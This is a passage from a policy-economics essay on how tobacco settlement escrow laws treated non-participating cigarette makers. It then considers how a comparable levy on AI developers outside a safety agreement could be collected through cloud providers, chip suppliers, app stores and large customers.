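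The later members' growth doesn't all come from outsiders joining either. Some early signers, helped by their exemption, could grow without anyone new signing.

For years after 2022, the outsiders' share of the cigarette market has to be estimated from other figures. The original members' largest possible payment cut rose from $1.37 billion for 2022 to $1.43 billion for 2024, according to NAAG's *OPM and SPM Maximum Potential NPM Adjustments IX (c)(1) and IX (c)(2)* (2025), while their shipments fell by 20% over the same period. Since their payments roughly follow shipments and rise with inflation, the cut must have grown from 22% of payments to about 27%. The percentage cut is three times the members' loss of market share beyond the threshold, which implies that outsiders held around 11% of the market in 2024 and later members around 16%. In 2025 the original members shipped 109.9 billion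 of the 159.9 billion cigarettes sold, or 69% (NAAG 2026).

### Whether outsiders paid

The attorneys general publish market shares and possible payment cuts each year, but those series don't include escrow deposits. At the 2003 rate, outsiders' 33.8 billion cigarettes would have required deposits of $566 million, minus the deposits on any sold in the four states without an escrow law, which gives a rough ceiling. If all outsiders had used the refund loophole as fully as a company with sales spread over four small states, only about $45 million would have stayed in escrow. The actual amount must lie between these figures.

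Some outsiders paid. S&M Brands, a family company in Virginia, refused to sign the tobacco settlement in 1998 because it would have owed money in states where it had never sold a cigarette. Its lawyer, Everett Gee, said in the West Virginia Record's *Little tobacco companies growth could trigger settlement reduction* (2006) that it had always made its deposits, then about $4.35 a carton. The South Dakota Department of Revenue's *Certified Tobacco Brands* still listed six outsiders in February 2026, including Xcaliber, which had told an Oklahoma court that closing the loophole would put it out of business.

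Once a state has a working directory, nearly all legal cigarette sales are by companies that pay, because a company that doesn't pay loses its listing. Evasion then shifts to untaxed packs. Officials still have to enforce the law, however. Arbitrators found that Washington had failed to enforce its escrow law diligently in each year from 2004 to 2007. In judging the states for 2004, they considered, among other things, whether officials had done audits.

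Some of the companies have also closed while their deposits remain in the accounts. In 2022 Hawaii passed a law that lets a bank ask a court to hand over the money in abandoned accounts.

### Comparing the states

All the settling states passed the same model law at about the same time, so the most useful comparisons are with states that did something different. Missouri kept the refund. Florida, Texas, Minnesota and Mississippi had settled separately and had no escrow law to enforce, so at first an outsider there owed nothing at all. Minnesota began to charge outsiders a fee in 2003, Mississippi in 2009 and Texas in 2013. The state keeps a fee, so it costs an outsider much more than a refundable deposit of the same size. The cost of escrow here uses the earlier estimate of 54 cents on the dollar:

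| Place | Charge per pack, before inflation | Cost to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, no fee | 0 | 0 |
| Missouri, company selling only there, 2003 rate | 33.5 cents, nearly all refunded | under 1 cent |
| State that closed the loophole, 2003 rate | 33.5 cents, held for 25 years | 18 cents |
| Minnesota, 2003 fee | 35 cents | 35 cents |
| Texas, 2013 fee | 55 cents | 55 cents |

If the charges hold outsiders back, the outsiders' share should be largest at the top of the table and smallest at the bottom. Florida fits this pattern. Dosal, a Miami maker of cheap brands, grew from a small local firm into one of the state's larger sellers while it paid neither settlement money nor escrow. But Dosal was also on South Dakota's 2026 list, so it can compete where it has to make deposits.

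Missouri's results are harder to interpret because the state has long had one of the lowest cigarette taxes in the country. A low tax attracts buyers from other states and makes a few cents' difference between brands a larger part of the price, so outsiders might have done well there even without the refund. Hawaii has the opposite problem, because its high tax and distance from other states might have kept outsiders' sales low anyway.

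The change in Texas allows a better test. A researcher could count outsiders' taxed packs in Texas and in Florida, where nothing changed, for a year before and after the Texas fee began in September 2013. If outsiders' share of taxed packs fell from 10% to 6% in Texas and from 10% to 9% in Florida (invented figures), the fee would account for three of the four points. The researcher would still need to check whether customers had switched to packs without a tax stamp.

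### Whether smoking fell

Americans bought 640 billion cigarettes in 1981, the peak year, 442 billion in 1999 and 160 billion in 2025. The rate of decline varied:

| Period | Average fall per year |
|---|---|
| 1981–1999 | 2.0% |
| 1999–2007 | 2.1% |
| 2007–2019 | 4.1% |
| 2019–2025 | 5.5% |

Cigarette sales fell no faster in the settlement's first eight years than in the 18 years before, but the series starts too late to show the initial effect. The attorneys general announced in March 2006 that sales had fallen by 21% under the agreement, while NAAG's series shows a fall of only 12% from 1999 to 2005. The difference is presumably due to a drop of about a tenth when companies raised prices at the end of 1998.

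A drop of that size is plausible. Viscusi and Hersch calculate that the 1998 agreement and the four separate settlements together worked like a tax of 40 cents a pack. Suppose a pack cost $2.20 before, the companies passed on the whole amount, and smokers buy 0.4% fewer cigarettes for each 1% rise in price, a common estimate. Sales would then fall by about 7%. The companies may have raised prices by more than the settlement cost them. Gee said in 2006 that they had, and he blamed the members' lost market share on greed. He guessed, as an interested party, that they would have lost 60% to 70% of the market without the states' protection.

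Ciliberto and Kuminoff tested a more careful version of his complaint in *Public Policy and Market Competition* (2010). They modelled how smokers choose between brands, allowing for addiction, which makes this year's price affect next year's sales. They then used the model to predict prices under different assumptions about how the companies compete. Assuming perfect foresight and constant costs per pack, they could not reject the hypothesis that the companies were colluding on prices over time. If the companies were colluding, the members' own pricing gave outsiders some of their room to grow.

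Neither approach isolates the effect of the escrow laws. Viscusi and Hersch convert the payments into a tax rate, and Ciliberto and Kuminoff study the whole change in the industry. The escrow laws arrived together with the settlement payments, price rises and advertising limits, and no state was left unaffected to serve as a comparison. Later changes make the laws' effect even harder to identify. Sales fell by 9% in 2009, the year the federal government raised its cigarette tax. States were also banning smoking in restaurants and other public places, and many smokers moved to e-cigarettes in the 2010s.

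The escrow laws' direct effect on cigarette sales was probably too small to detect. In 2003 a deposit cost an outsider about 18 cents a pack. On a $3 pack that is a 6% rise, which would cut purchases by 2.4%. Outsiders had 8.4% of the market, so national sales would fall by 0.2%, or less than a billion cigarettes in a year when the market shrank by 14 billion.

The indirect effect could be several times larger. Without the deposits, members would have had to hold their prices down to keep customers. If the laws let members charge 10 cents more on a $3.50 pack, sales would fall by another 1%. Nobody can observe what members would have charged without escrow laws, so estimates of this effect depend on the economist's model.

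Cigarette sales are only a stand-in for harm, because smoking-related disease takes decades to appear. The problem would be worse for AI. Suppose a safety scheme cut the chance of a disaster from 2% a year to 1%. The chance of ten years without a disaster would rise from 82% to 90%, so a quiet decade would be almost as likely if the scheme had done nothing. A government would have to judge the scheme on more frequent events, by tracking how many powerful models had outside tests before release, how serious the reported incidents were and how quickly developers fixed them. It would also need those figures from before the scheme began.

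### Who could collect from an AI outsider

The cigarette laws worked best where goods passed through a few licensed businesses. Cloud providers are the nearest equivalent for AI. Many companies use AI models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which host the models, count the tokens and bill for them. A government could publish a directory of developers that are members or have paid the levy, and allow cloud providers to sell models only from the developers listed.

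If an outsider sells through a cloud provider, the provider could deduct the levy before passing on the developer's money. At the earlier rate of 11.5% of revenue, it would deduct $5.75 million from sales of $50 million. For open-weight models, the provider would owe the levy itself, as an importer does for a foreign cigarette maker. A threat like Oregon's, to ban everything an importer handles, would not be credible against Amazon because too many businesses depend on the company. It would also be unnecessary, since Amazon has plenty of assets and a court can easily reach it.

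A bond could protect the government against nonpayment by outsiders that sell directly. Tobacco bonds are based on past sales, so in a fast-growing market they can fall short of the levy owed. Collecting the levy quarterly would nearly fix this. If sales grow steadily and triple in a year, the last quarter accounts for 36% of that year's sales, and a bond equal to the whole of the previous year's levy covers 92% of the levy for that quarter. A new developer has no past sales, so the law would also need a minimum bond, perhaps based on the computing power the developer has rented.

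Cloud providers such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon are awkward tax collectors because they also develop their own models. A provider that must check a rival's sales and can remove it for late payment gains both information and power. The regulator should therefore decide who is on the list, and the provider should only apply it. Microsoft and Amazon also did not sign the White House Accord, so they would owe any levy tied to it as well as collect it.

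There are even fewer chip suppliers, and a charge on each AI chip would reach developers that never sell through a cloud. But the supplier doesn't know what a buyer will run, and the same chip may run both members' and outsiders' models. The government would have to charge every buyer and refund those that could show they used only members' models. The charge would miss chips sold before the law took effect, and a foreign developer could avoid it by using chips from a foreign maker.

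App stores could collect the levy on consumer subscriptions. Apple and Google control most app downloads to phones and already take a share of many payments. A developer could avoid collection by selling subscriptions on its website, much as some smokers avoided taxes by ordering cigarettes online until Congress restricted the trade in 2010. An app store could still remove the app of a company that hadn't paid, which would hurt an outsider that depends on new users.

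Large customers could pay the levy themselves. The European Union already collects value-added tax this way on many foreign services. For example, a business that buys software from abroad reports the tax on its own return. An American bank that bought tokens directly from a foreign outsider could do the same, and its auditors would notice if it didn't. Governments could also refuse to buy from developers outside the directory. Neither rule would cover households, and small firms would often ignore the reporting rule.

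### Where collection fails

An AI model is harder to identify than a branded pack in a shop, because a software company's customers usually can't tell which model they are using. A seller could slightly adjust an outsider's open-weight model, rename it and present it as its own. The regulator might ask cloud providers to register a digital fingerprint of each model they host, but changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint. Inspectors would need access to the model itself to recognise that it was derived from one on the banned list, and smaller hosts might not know where their models came from.

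An offshore developer with no American office, bank account or cloud contract has little the government can seize. The directory can require it to appoint a local agent and post a bond before it sells. A developer that wants business customers may agree, but one that serves consumers from its own website may not. The government could then order banks to stop payments and internet providers to block the site. These measures would be much harsher than a levy, yet stopping payments would not affect free services, and people could get around the block by disguising their location.

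Pressure through app stores can be only partial, as the case of the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows. In January 2025 its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy while the country's data protection authority investigated the company. That same week, Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model on their clouds. A levy on cloud providers would have covered those sales, which were outside the app stores' control.

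Nothing on this list reaches a business that runs an open-weight model on its own machines. The state could estimate such use and compensate members for it, as New York does for cigarettes sold on reservations, but New York's experts gave estimates of packs sold in physical shops that differed by a factor of more than four. Download counts would be a worse guide, since they treat a student who tries a model once the same as a company that runs it all day.
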